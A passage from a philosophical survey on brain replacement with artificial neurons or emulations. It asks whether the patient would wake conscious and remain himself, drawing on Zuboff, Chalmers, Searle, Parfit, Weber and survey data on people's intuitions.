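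Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, hold a view they call biological idealism, in which experience is fundamental and matter is its outward appearance. It implies that a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject, and that a machine begging for its life is only a mimic. They distinguish what an experience is like from a deeper kind of experience, which is undergoing the process of life. Someone who loses a toe under anaesthetic undergoes the loss in this deeper sense without feeling it.

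This makes the standard case puzzling, because the patient's body never stops living, so he seems to remain a subject in the deeper sense throughout the operation, even while his skull is empty. The distinction doesn't settle whether he would feel anything afterwards. Bekkers and Ciaunica concede that observation alone can't decide between such world views, and they rely on coherence and simplicity. Every subject we know of is alive, but each also has a nervous system that processes information, so the pattern fits functionalism just as well.

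### Playing a brain back to itself

Many neuroscientists assume that the firing of neurons produces experience. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain*, tests this idea by keeping the firing and removing everything else. In his story, a young man's body is rotting away, so his friends keep his brain in a bath and stimulate it to fire as it would during pleasant experiences. Then a drunken watchman splits the brain in half. Wires between the halves would deliver signals slightly late, so the friends instead give each half a cartridge that supplies, at the right moments, the signals the other half would have sent.

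The halves no longer affect each other. The friends reason that neither half could notice the difference, so they move the halves to separate laboratories and see no harm in running them on different days. A thousand years later, each neuron has its own bath and attendant. One attendant then realises that if none of these changes mattered, a single neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience. Any ordinary head would already contain all the necessary firing. This is absurd, so the friends must have removed something that matters, and Zuboff leaves the reader to work out what it was.

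In 2022, Gidon, Aru and Larkum reworked the story in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* with techniques that neuroscientists already use on small numbers of cells. They imagine recording every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then play the recording back into the same neurons, using amplifiers that hold each cell at its recorded voltage and override any input from its neighbours. She presses the button again, because the replay also drives the neurons that move her hand. Next they block every synapse. Finally, they cut out her visual cortex and move it away from the rest of her brain, while the replay continues in both parts. At every stage of the replay, her neurons fire exactly as they did when she saw the green light.

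The theories differ on when she would lose consciousness. Integrated information theory implies that she loses it as soon as the replay starts, because her neurons no longer affect one another. On a field theory, she may keep it until the surgeons move her visual cortex, which changes the shape of the field. Searle's view gives no definite answer, because the powers needed for consciousness might lie in something as local as a signal travelling along a nerve fibre. Gidon and colleagues think that several leading theories, including the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, would need an extra assumption to avoid attributing experience to scattered neurons.

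The replay also weakens Searle's comparison of consciousness to digestion. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but Gidon and colleagues point out that a real stomach would digest food if recorded contractions and secretions were replayed in it, and a heart driven in the same way would pump blood. If a replayed brain produced no experience, consciousness would differ from digestion in requiring the parts to act on one another. That would suggest that organisation matters, as functionalists say, though not that it is enough for consciousness.

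In the standard case, surgeons could similarly install a device that ignored the incoming nerves and played back the signals that the patient's own brain would have sent in his first minute awake. He would open his eyes, turn towards his wife and ask for water, but he would not react if she said something unexpected. By Chalmers's definition, such a device lacks the brain's organisation, just as a videotape of someone's life does, so functionalists can deny that anyone is awake.

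The 2025 paper by Gidon and colleagues shows an awkward consequence of this answer. They simulated a small visual system with five neurons. Green light made all five fire, while red or blue light made only one fire. They then replayed the recording for green with an amplifier that injected current only if a neuron deviated from the recording. When they showed the network green light during the replay, no neuron deviated, so the amplifier injected nothing and the neurons drove one another just as they would have without it. But the network could no longer have responded differently to red, so by the functionalist's standard it was not performing the same computation. If consciousness depends on that computation, the amplifier would alter consciousness even though it injected no current. Integrated information theory has the same consequence.

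Functionalists could reply that the idle amplifier isn't part of the network. A wine glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Likewise, the neurons keep their own tendency to respond to red, even though the amplifier could override them. Gidon and colleagues argue that the amplifier has become part of the computation because it limits which states the system can reach. The functionalist reply seems reasonable as long as the amplifier is idle, but it requires a principled way to decide where a conscious system ends, and functionalists have not agreed on one.

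### What each view predicts

As Block explained to Carroll, illusionists usually accept that there are conscious states but deny that these are what people think they are. On this view, the patient's living brain never had the mysterious qualia that philosophers describe, only states that led him to believe in them. A device with the same organisation would have the same states, so he would wake in the same sense as anyone else, without such qualia.

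The table gives each view's prediction for a finished device that works as its engineers intended. Artificial neurons and a whole artificial brain share a column because each view's prediction is the same for both once no living brain tissue is left.

| View | Artificial neurons or a whole artificial brain | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Device that matches only behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
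| Functionalism | Someone wakes if the copy is fine enough | Someone wakes if stored numbers can have the brain's organisation | No reason to expect anyone to wake |
| Illusionism | The patient wakes in the only sense in which anyone does | The same, on the same condition as for functionalism | Probably nobody, since the inner states are missing |
| Searle | Open, depending on whether the parts have the brain's causal powers | The program is not enough to wake anyone | The behaviour is not enough to show that anyone is awake |
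| Seth | Doubtful, but more plausible the more lifelike the parts are | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Block | Open, and more likely if the parts work as neurons do | Open, at roughly even odds | Nobody wakes if the device only looks up replies |
| Integrated information theory | Someone wakes if the physical links closely match the brain's | Nobody like the patient, only many small systems | Depends on the hardware, whatever the behaviour |
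| Field theories | Someone wakes only if the device reproduces the brain's field | Nobody, unless engineers add the field | Nobody, unless engineers add the field |
| Substance dualism | Depends on whether the mind can act through the device | The same | The same |
| Biological idealism | The living body remains a subject, but whether it feels anything is unclear | The same | The same |

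## Whether the one who wakes would be the patient

After a successful operation, a man might wake in the patient's body, ask for the patient's wife by name and remember their wedding. Even if he is conscious and everything feels to him just as it would have felt to the patient, he might still be somebody else. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an extract from a 2010 paper, illustrates this with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and therefore, on Chalmers's own principle, the same experiences. But if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Philosophers call the two qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same).

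The patient has a selfish reason to care whether the person who wakes would be him. If the doctors warn him that this person will have a severe headache, he needs to know whether to dread the pain as his own or feel sorry for someone else.

### Memory, brain, animal and soul

On psychological accounts of identity, a person continues as long as his memories, intentions and character carry on. The links can be indirect. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid described an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer. The young officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. Modern defenders of the psychological account usually accept that overlapping memories still connect the general with the boy. The man who wakes is linked to the patient in the same way. If the copy was out of date, he may have lost his memories of a few days, but people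 with concussion can lose recent memories too.

The memories also need the right sort of cause. If engineers who had never heard of the patient happened to build a device containing all his memories, hardly anyone would think that he had woken up in it. In the standard case, the engineers copy his brain. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes two views on whether copying is enough. On the wide view, any causal route will do, including a scanner and a data file, so the patient wakes. On the narrow view, which Weber thinks has the best claim to be the standard one, the memories must come from a brain that continues to exist and work. The patient's brain has been removed, so on this view the man who wakes is someone else with accurate memories of the patient's life.

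Unger (1990), in *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, describes his account of identity as psychologically aimed and physically based. Presumably he means that we want our minds to continue, and that they continue only if the physical things that support them do. He accuses Derek Parfit and other influential philosophers of "vastly" underrating physical continuity. He claims only that his account holds if our general picture of the world is right, not that it follows from the meaning of the word "person".

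Physical continuity has to mean that one object lasts while its matter changes. As Nautilus' *You Won’t Survive a Merger with AI* points out, anyone who was simply the matter in their first-grade body would have ceased to exist some time ago. Physical continuity might therefore let a patient survive gradual replacement, but it counts against the survival of a patient whose surgeons take out the whole brain and put in another.

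Animalists think that each of us is a human organism. On the usual version of this view, the brain is one organ among others. If machines keep the patient breathing, his body stays alive throughout the operation, so he survives with an artificial brain, as Barney Clark did with an artificial heart. He survives even if nobody ever wakes, just as he would in a permanent coma. The standard case is therefore quite different from mind uploading, in which the patient's mind is supposed to move to a computer and his body may be destroyed.

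According to Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024), the classic challenge to animalism is that we could survive a brain transplant but no animal could. Dennett's comic short story *Where Am I?* says that if Tom and Dick switch brains, Tom is the one with Dick's former body. If surgeons moved the patient's living brain to a new body and left the device in his old one, most animalists would have to say that he would be the man with the device. Unger objects that a biological view of ourselves fits badly with our concern for our own futures. Some animalists reply that the whole organism goes where its brain goes, because the brain supports the capacities typical of our kind. On their view, the patient would leave his body when the surgeons removed his brain.

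*Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (Brenner, 2024) considers the possibility that uploaded people are immaterial souls. If the patient is a soul, he wakes only if his soul attaches itself to the device, and a different soul might do so instead. Whether the patient woke would have a definite answer, but if the device holds his memories, the new soul would remember his wedding too, and nobody, including his wife and the man who woke, could find out which soul it was.

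### Parfit's way out

Parfit thought the patient was wrong to worry about whether the one who wakes would really be him. *A Response* (Parfit 1987) describes a scanner that destroys Parfit's brain and body while recording the exact states of all his cells. A machine on Mars then uses the record to build an identical brain and body from new matter. Some readers see this as a way of travelling, others as a way of dying. Parfit concluded that someone who knows all these facts has nothing left to discover, and that "Is it really him?" is an empty question.

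Parfit supported this with a case of division. If surgeons moved one hemisphere of your brain to a new body and destroyed the other, and the person who woke had your memories and character, most people would say that you had survived. Now suppose they move each hemisphere to a different body and both patients recover. They are two people, so they can't both be you, and neither has a better claim to be. But it would be absurd to mourn you, because one success would count as survival and a second can't turn that into death. Parfit concluded that what you had reason to want was psychological continuity with someone in the future, and after the division you have it with two people.

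On this view the patient should care about the headache as much as if it were certainly his. But the case of division doesn't quite establish this. Each of the two resulting people has half of a living brain, so someone could agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters and still hold, with Unger, that physical continuity is part of what does. To show that an artificial brain is as good as a living hemisphere, Parfit must also show that the cause of psychological continuity is unimportant, which is the point on which the wide and narrow views differ.

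### One device, reached in two ways

In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, Kurzweil (2002) describes two hypothetical procedures on himself. In the first, someone makes a complete copy of him while he sleeps. He would regard this "Ray 2" as another person, and would object if anyone suggested that the original Ray was now unnecessary. In the second, surgeons replace a tiny part of his brain, find that he is still there, and repeat this until they have replaced all of it. Kurzweil seems to have survived, but the resulting man is equivalent to Ray 2 and so also seems to be someone else. Kurzweil asks when that change could have happened.

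Chalmers bases an argument on the second operation, in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month until, after 100 months, it is all silicon. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain seems very unlikely to create a new person. If Dave is the same person after each month as before it, he is the same person after all 100. If 1 per cent seems too much, the surgeons could replace one neuron at a time. Anyone who still denies that Dave fully survives must say either that replacing a single neuron can in effect kill a person, or that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers replies to the second option that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains may then be gradually killing us too.

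Chalmers then shortens the operation from years to hours, minutes and seconds, until the surgeons replace everything at once. It is hard to see why Dave should survive a replacement that takes seconds but not an instant one. Chalmers is less sure of this last step. His best case for the slow operation has Dave awake throughout, with a single stream of consciousness, and the patient in the standard case has no such stream. An unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival, since people whose brains fell electrically silent during heart surgery were still themselves afterwards, though they also kept their brains.

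Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the path makes no difference. They compare three procedures:

1. Surgeons replace the neurons a few at a time.
2. Tiny devices settle beside the neurons, learn what each one does, and all take over at the flip of a master switch.
3. Technicians freeze the brain, slice it, scan it, and build an artificial brain from the scan.

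The standard case is most like the third, except that the new brain goes into the old skull. Wiley and Koene suppose that all three procedures produce the same device, down to the last atom.

They first argue that the second and third deserve the same verdict, because distance can't matter. Even a chip that replaces a neuron in place sits some 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre away from it. Added up over a whole brain, these shifts come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Nothing actually moves that far, just as 80,000 spectators who each move half a metre to the left haven't travelled 40 kilometres. But the argument works without the total, because nobody can name a distance at which moving the work of a brain would replace one person with another.

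Wiley and Koene connect the first procedure with the second by varying the speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means replacing a million every second. If the patient survives the slow operation but not the instant one, there must be either an exact speed at which he starts to die or a range of speeds that produce mixtures, such as 30 per cent of the patient and 70 per cent of somebody new. Both seem absurd to them, because the finished brains are identical down to the atom and no test could detect the supposed change. They conclude that the patient survives either all three procedures or none, and they favour the view that he survives all three.

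This doesn't follow just from the devices being the same. A perfect forgery of a painting might match the original atom for atom and still be a forgery because of where it came from. Chalmers's twin is exactly like him but isn't him. Weber says that a perfect duplicate of his future self, with no causal connection to him, wouldn't even be a candidate for being him. Wiley and Koene therefore have to show that speed and distance, though part of the history, don't affect identity.

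### Weber's case for the slow operation

Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary things. A car whose owner replaces the worn parts over many years is still the same car. But if mechanics throw away every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones, the result is a different car.

Weber explains the difference between slow and instant replacement by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states produce its later ones. A tree exists today largely because of the state it was in yesterday. In his example, an object has 100 equal parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, there are never more than three new parts, so old parts are responsible for 97 per cent of the object's next state. The figure falls to 85 per cent at five parts per unit, 70 per cent at ten, and zero if all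 100 are replaced at once. Weber concludes that the slow operation turns the same brain from living tissue into silicon, while the instant one destroys it and supplies another. On the narrow view of identity, the patient therefore survives only the slow operation.

The weakest part of Weber's argument is the idea that new parts become old ones. A graft needs time to grow into a tree, but a chip that does its neuron's job perfectly does so from the start, and only its age has to change after that. Weber's other requirement, that each step leave most of the object in place, doesn't depend on this idea and still separates the two operations, though it leaves hard cases between them. If surgeons replaced half the brain, waited a year and replaced the other half, Weber would have to allow either a sharp limit on how much a step can replace or a case in which it is indeterminate whether the patient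 survived. He accepts that there may be such indeterminate cases, and thinks they seem impossible mainly because we imagine our own survival from the inside and can't picture half having an experience.

Weber's argument also assumes that the person goes where the brain goes. To an animalist of the usual kind, the standard case replaces only about 2 per cent of the patient's weight and leaves the same patient, however quickly the surgeons work. A car with a new engine is likewise still the same car. Weber has found a real difference between the two operations, but whether it matters to the patient depends on which account of identity is right.

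Wiley and Koene's preferred account treats a person as a pattern that different brains can carry, much as different copies can carry the same book. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading is possible only if a mind is something abstract like this. But then a person could have many instances, as a book can have many copies, while the leading theories of identity assume that a mind is a particular thing. The comparison with books is least helpful for experiences, which is where the patient most needs it, because two instances of the patient with headaches would have two separate headaches, whereas two copies of a novel share one plot.

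Chalmers, who says he has no settled view, calls gradual uploading the safest method and would hesitate to undergo a destructive one. That seems sensible advice for anyone who has the choice. The patient survives both operations on the wide view and the usual version of animalism, but on the narrow view he may survive only the gradual one.

### Tye on history and experience

The philosopher Michael Tye thinks that history can affect experience as well as identity. He starts from cases that Ned Block invented. In one, tiny people inside a robot's head pass messages in a pattern that matches the functional organisation of a mind. In another, a person's body gradually takes up matter in which a tiny crew produces the behaviour of each elementary particle. Tye judges that the robot has no experience but that the person stays conscious, as does someone whose neurons surgeons replace one by one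 with equivalent chips. Since function alone doesn't separate these cases, he infers that their different histories best explain the difference in consciousness.

If he is right, a patient whose brain was replaced gradually would keep his headache, while a newly built duplicate might feel nothing. Whether anyone wakes would then depend partly on how the brain was replaced, and Chalmers couldn't extend his argument about Joe from gradual replacement to the standard case.

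Cuda considered a similar case and reached the opposite conclusion. He too thought that a man whose neurons were replaced by tiny operators would stay conscious, but he inferred that we should stop trusting our reaction to odd machines. Tye trusts that reaction and gives up the idea that a system's present state determines what it experiences. Cuda's choice seems better. Our reaction to a head full of little people may only show that it is unfamiliar, whereas Tye has to accept that the past can affect what a system experiences without leaving any trace in its present state. Chalmers found that idea very strange when he discussed the switch.

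Even on Tye's view, there may be some hope for the patient. Engineers copied the device's states from a brain that had spent decades seeing colours and having headaches, so the device isn't entirely without a history. Tye would have to say whether copying a brain's states also transfers its history. Weber faces much the same question about identity.

### The brain in the next room

In the standard case, the surgeons don't have to destroy the brain they remove. Suppose the hospital keeps it alive and anaesthetised in a tank, while the man with the device goes home and returns to work. A month later, a technician connects the brain to a camera, a microphone and a loudspeaker and lets the anaesthetic wear off. The brain asks through the loudspeaker whether the operation is over, and both it and the man with the device remember signing the consent form.

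The man at home and the voice can't both be the patient. If each were identical to him, they would be identical to each other, but one could die while the other lived, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post observes about a similar procedure. Chalmers says it is natural to compare reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma. The voice therefore has a very strong claim to be the patient, and the man at home seemed to be him only until the voice was heard.

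Chalmers builds an argument against instant replacement from a case like this, in which an upload exists alongside the original Dave. The upload isn't Dave while the original survives, and destroying the original can't turn the upload into him, so the upload isn't Dave after the original is gone either. One reply is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so the upload is Dave only if there is no better candidate. In the hospital case, this could mean that the man at home was the patient for a month and stopped being him when a technician across town turned off a drip. The man himself need not have changed, and Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on something outside him.

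He thinks the optimist does better to treat the case as a division like Parfit's. Wiley and Koene similarly recommend saying that the patient has branched into two successors of equal standing, and Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, denies that only the successor with the original body continues him. This avoids the contradiction, but the two successors still have only one house, one job and one wife between them, and most people would probably feel that the voice in the tank had been robbed of them.

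On the narrow view and on Unger's, the voice belongs to the patient, and the man at home has spent a month living someone else's life, sincerely believing it was his own. The usual form of animalism implies instead that the patient is the man at home and that a surgically removed brain is asking for his wife. This is hard to believe, and it counts against the easy account of the patient's survival that animalism seemed to offer.

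The revived brain is also a problem for gradual replacement, which Wiley and Koene point out could leave an intact original too. Surgeons might keep every neuron they took from Dave over the 100 months and reassemble them in a tank. Weber could answer that the brain in Dave's head had continued without a break and that the one in the tank was only a reconstruction from its old parts. He couldn't give that answer in the standard case, because the brain in the tank was never taken apart.

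### Dennett and his spare brain

Dennett's story begins with a mission to recover a warhead buried under Tulsa. Its radiation damages only brains, so surgeons leave his in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. He looks at his brain through the glass and tries to think "here I am, in the vat", but can't do it with any conviction. When the radio links fail underground, he suddenly finds himself in Houston without a body. By this stage, it seems clear that he goes with his brain rather than his body.

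The scientists give Dennett a new body and tell him about Hubert, a computer copy of Yorick. Hubert has been receiving the same signals as Yorick and working out the same responses, and a switch determines which of them controls the body. Dennett flips it and notices nothing. At the end of the story he flips it again in front of an audience, and a desperate voice thanks God that he has finally done so. The two had drifted slightly out of step, the difference had grown, and for about two weeks the one not in control had helplessly felt the body do things he hadn't chosen.

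The passenger resembles Searle's trapped patient, but a whole working brain supports the passenger's separate thoughts, so Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think he is impossible. It is harder to say how many people there were before the drift. Either there was only one, and a tiny random error turned him into two, or there were two from the moment Hubert started, sharing a life without either suspecting it. Bostrom counts two identical brains as having two experiences, so he should presumably say there were two from the start.

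Surgeons could prepare for the standard case by running the artificial brain beside the living one for months, checking that its responses matched, and then transferring control. This would test the copy very well, but it would leave a living brain to dispose of. Someone who cares only about the pattern will think nothing is lost if the surgeons destroy that brain while the two still match. If the brains had diverged for two weeks, the surgeons would be killing someone with thoughts that nobody else had. On the brain-based view, they would be killing the patient whether or not the brains still matched.

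### What philosophers answered

Professional philosophers answered a question about a related case in the PhilPapers Survey in the autumn of 2020. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* (2020) gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5 per cent "survival", and 18.4 per cent something else.

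Opinion was more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40.1 per cent for death and 35.2 per cent for survival. The rebuilt traveller has an ordinary living brain, so few people would doubt that he is conscious. Death's share was 14 points higher for uploading, and the difference may come largely from doubts about machine consciousness rather than about identity. The comparison is rough, because fewer people answered the uploading question, which was an optional extra for most of them.

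Answers about the teletransporter depended heavily on people's theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, supporters of a psychological view chose survival over death by 67 per cent to 22, while supporters of a biological view chose death by 70 to 12. Psychological views were the most popular in 2020, at 43.7 per cent, against 19.1 for biological ones. Some philosophers distrust any verdict on cases like these. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, this is largely because experiments seem to show that people judge them inconsistently.

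The uploading question differs from the standard case. It is about a digital emulation, so a supporter of integrated information theory could answer "death" and still expect someone to wake with an artificial brain wired like a living one. It leaves out the body, so an animalist who pictured a computer on a desk might answer "death" but think that the patient in the hospital bed had survived. It also leaves open whether the replacement is gradual, which Weber considers decisive. Finally, it combines two questions that the standard case keeps apart, so a philosopher who thinks that nobody would be conscious and one who expects a conscious stranger with the patient's memories would both have answered "death".

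## What the outcome would show about minds in machines

For the question of whether a machine can have a mind, it doesn't matter whether the man who wakes is the patient. A stranger with the patient's memories would do just as well, provided that he was conscious. The inference from his waking runs as follows:

1. After the operation, someone is conscious.
2. The artificial brain does for this person's consciousness whatever a living brain does for ours.
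3. The artificial brain is a machine.
4. So a machine can do what a living brain does for consciousness.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because whatever actually happens is possible. The man's words wouldn't prove to a sceptic that he was conscious, since an isomorph would say them whether or not it was conscious. But even someone who grants that he is conscious can reject the conclusion.

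A substance dualist can say that the patient's soul is conscious and merely uses the device, as it once used the brain. If so, the patient's waking would show that a soul can work through a machine. The dualist can still accept the conclusion as worded, but it would mean much less than people hoped, because on this view the living brain never produced consciousness either.

*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends the thesis that only living creatures literally have psychological states, and that nonliving machines such as sophisticated robots do not. Since the patient is a living creature, a defender of the thesis could say that he thinks with a mechanical organ, much as Barney Clark lived with one, and that this is no evidence about robots. To answer this, surgeons would have to replace the rest of his body too, as Turing imagined. If the patient were still conscious when no living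 part was left, the thesis would be false.

### If the living brain is already a machine

What the patient's waking would prove depends on what "machine" means. Searle already counts human beings as thinking machines, and he thinks an artificial machine could obviously think too if its nervous system were sufficiently like ours. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because we fit many such descriptions ourselves. He denies only that something could think solely because it runs the right program.

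| What "machine" means | What the patient's waking would prove |
|---|---|
| A physical system that works by cause and effect | Nothing new, since every conscious person is already an example |
| Something that people have made | That such a machine can support a mind, even if technicians grew the new brain from living cells |
| Something that people have made from nonliving parts | The same, if the device contains no living tissue |
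| Something that thinks solely because of the program it runs | Nothing conclusive, even if the device was an emulation |

Most people who wonder whether machines can have minds are probably thinking of machines with nonliving parts. If a patient woke with silicon neurons, that would refute the view that a mind requires living cells, but Searle could accept the result without changing his position.

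Even if the patient woke with an emulation, Searle could attribute this to the computer's hardware. But Searle himself says that a computer's other causal properties are irrelevant to its program, because the same program can run on something that lacks them. Engineers could therefore test the objection by running the emulation on several very different kinds of computer. The hardware would be the likely explanation if a patient was conscious on only one of them. If patients were conscious on all of them, it would be hard to name anything relevant that the computers shared except the organisation the program gave them.

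The word "artificial" can also mislead. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, point out that an artificial flower isn't a flower, but artificial lighting is lighting. If the man who wakes is conscious, his mind is artificial only in the sense that the lighting is, so he has a real mind and a real headache.

### One success and many failures

A single conscious patient would prove that a mind can depend on an artificial brain, but a single failure would prove very little, even if doctors could detect consciousness perfectly. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that silicon can support consciousness, and that if it can, any one operation has a 5 per cent chance of working. If the patient is conscious, the observer should become certain that silicon can support consciousness. If the patient is not, the observer's estimate should fall to just under 59 per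 cent. Twenty independent failures would lower it to about 35 per cent.

Failures would be stronger evidence against consciousness in silicon if there were good reason to expect success. If silicon can support consciousness, each operation might have an even chance of working. On that assumption, five failures would reduce the observer's confidence that it can from 60 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. Early operations would be the most likely to fail even if silicon can support consciousness, so their failures would be the least informative.

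If the patient did not wake, the engineers would first suspect a poor copy. They might have measured the strength of the connections badly, which they could check by comparing the device with recordings of the living brain. They might also have modeled the brain at the wrong level of detail, so that every artificial neuron followed its rule but the design left out something that mattered, such as the chemicals that diffuse between cells. Even a good device might have started in the wrong state and settled into something like deep sleep, in which case they could restart it. Chalmers's principle covers only systems with the same functional organization as the original brain, so a bad copy's failure to wake would not be evidence against it.

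The remaining explanation is that the material was wrong. Even this would be evidence only against that particular material. Searle himself allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff from ours.

Without the perfect detector, nobody would notice a failure caused only by the material, because a patient whose artificial brain had the right organisation would still behave normally. The doctors would record a success, even though this is the failure that would count most against functionalism.

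For these reasons, a convincing case that machine minds are impossible would probably require a theory rather than a series of failed operations. McLaughlin and Rose say it is an open question whether the laws of nature allow sentient robots. For all anyone knows, such a robot might be as impossible as a machine that transmits information faster than light. Physicists reject faster-than-light transmitters because a well-tested theory explains why none would work, but nobody has a comparable theory of consciousness.

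### Machines that copy nobody

If engineers copied every neuron and the patient woke up, they would know that the copy included everything consciousness needs, but not which parts were necessary. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) similarly recommends reproducing the patterns of activity in our neurons as the best chance of building a robot with real sensations, because nobody knows in detail what causes our own.

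The result would still make it more plausible that some other machines are conscious. Suppose engineers made a second device of the same kind but altered its connections so that it held memories belonging to nobody. If the patient's device felt a headache, it is hard to see why the second should feel nothing, unless experience depends on history, as Tye thinks. The same goes for an artificial infant brain that began with no memories and learned from scratch. The less a machine's organisation resembles that of any brain, the less we could infer about it from the patient's waking.

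The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) imagines Harry, a flawless human simulator. It argues that, because Harry behaves in every circumstance as a human might, we have as much evidence that he has experiences as we have that other people do. Searle partly agrees, saying we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to such a robot, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. After a successful brain replacement, nobody could object to Harry just because he was made of silicon, but they could still object that his insides worked quite differently from a brain's.

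McLaughlin and Rose give the simpler example of a robot of silicon and steel that behaves exactly like a newborn baby or a koala. They think engineers may soon be able to build one, because neither babies nor koalas do anything very complicated. In their view, the robot would feel nothing, although babies and koalas certainly feel pain. Most functionalists could agree about the robot, since its internal organisation might be nothing like a baby's.

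Language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, resemble people far more in what they write than in how they work. Their units derive from the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 simplified the neuron to a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) contrasts present systems with the brain's highly varied cells and complex networks. A language model isn't an isomorph of anyone, so Chalmers's principle doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A patient who woke with silicon neurons would refute the objection that silicon can't feel, but people could still doubt that language models are conscious on the grounds that they have no body or that their parts are connected in the wrong way.

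### Populations and water pipes

If Chalmers is right, some very strange systems would also be conscious, such as the one in the later stages of Cuda's story. By then, most of the homunculi in Fred's head have no living neurons left to work on, so they put away their instruments and call out to one another the states their neurons would have been in. Those at the edges still adjust Fred's nerves.

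If ordinary people with radios replaced the homunculi, this would be very close to a case Ned Block devised as an objection to functionalism. In Sprevak's (2006) version, each of the 1.3 billion people in China gets a two-way radio and does the work of one neuron in your brain. (Chalmers puts the number of neurons at about 100 billion, so each person would have to do the work of about 77.) Sprevak uses the case to argue that a computer probably couldn't have human feelings. If organisation were enough to produce feelings, the nation as a whole might get your headache, in addition to any headaches its citizens had.

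In Searle's version, a man receives Chinese symbols and looks up in a program written in English which water valves to open and close. Each connection between the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the right answers come out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the pipes do, alone or together with the man.

Anyone who agrees that the pipes would have no experience, despite having the brain's organisation, can use them against Chalmers. His principle that the same organisation gives the same experience would then be false, and the patient might not wake either. Chalmers replies, as he does about chips, that neurons producing experience is just as odd, so what seems odd to us is a poor guide to what is possible.

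His answer weakens the objection but gives no reason to think the pipes are conscious. We accept that neurons produce experience, odd as that is, because each of us has experiences, and nobody has similar evidence about a plumbing system. Chalmers relies on the gradual series to argue that the pipes are conscious. He argues that if the nation feels nothing, someone between you and the nation has faded experience and doesn't know it. Opponents who accept Mogensen's or Block's answer about Joe, the half-replaced man, can give the same answer here.

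A successful operation with silicon chips would affect this dispute indirectly. Many people find it obvious that a box of chips can't feel pain. They would have been wrong, so they would have less reason to trust the same intuition about pipes or radios. The dispute would remain open, because a nation of people communicating by radio would run far more slowly than a brain, and consciousness might require the parts to interact quickly.

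### How people judge such cases

Both sides in this debate appeal to what seems absurd, so it matters how widely people share these reactions. In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz concluded that people pay special attention to physical make-up when they decide whether something has experiences. Reuter gives some of their figures in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*. On a scale from 1 (sounds weird) to 7 (sounds natural), people rated "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" 6.1 on average, but "Acme Corporation feels regret" only 2.8. This is weak evidence about Block's nation, because an ordinary company isn't organised like a brain.

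An experiment published in 2010 came much closer to the standard case. Each of the 95 participants read one of four descriptions of someone called David, who was either a human or a robot and had either a brain or a computer processor. In one version, David was a man whose neurons had been replaced by microchips. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that David believed that 2 + 2 = 4, and that he felt pain.

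Of the 25 people who read about the man with microchips, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Of the 23 who read about a robot with a human brain, 9 agreed and 7 disagreed. But the published test statistics imply that 18 of the 22 people who read about an ordinary man agreed. Answers about belief did not differ significantly between the four versions. A second experiment asked about emotions instead of pain, and people were again divided about the man with microchips.

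The groups were small, but given the split in their answers, a philosopher who finds it obvious either that the patient would feel nothing or that he would feel everything can't claim to speak for common sense. Many participants seem to have thought that microchips could support a belief about arithmetic but were unsure whether they could support pain.

McLaughlin and Rose asked people about robots that matched living things only from the outside. In one version, a Japanese company builds robot babies to train teenagers in childcare, and nobody can tell them from real babies even after a whole day of caring for them. Other versions used a robot koala, mantis or Venus flytrap. The questions covered pain, itches, warmth and pressure. Participants tended not to attribute pain to the robots. Most functionalists could agree with them, so this result doesn't favour biological naturalism.

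Asking people about consciousness is also difficult. Reuter argues that the word isn't part of everyday vocabulary, and that when people say someone was "knocked unconscious", they mean that he was no longer awake and responsive. People who say the patient would be conscious might therefore only be predicting that he would open his eyes. Questions about particular experiences have problems too. In a study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, people were fairly willing to say that a simple robot saw red (5.15 on a seven-point scale) but not that it felt pain (2.54), while philosophers mostly denied both. Ordinary people may not share the philosophers' view that seeing red and feeling pain belong in the same category.

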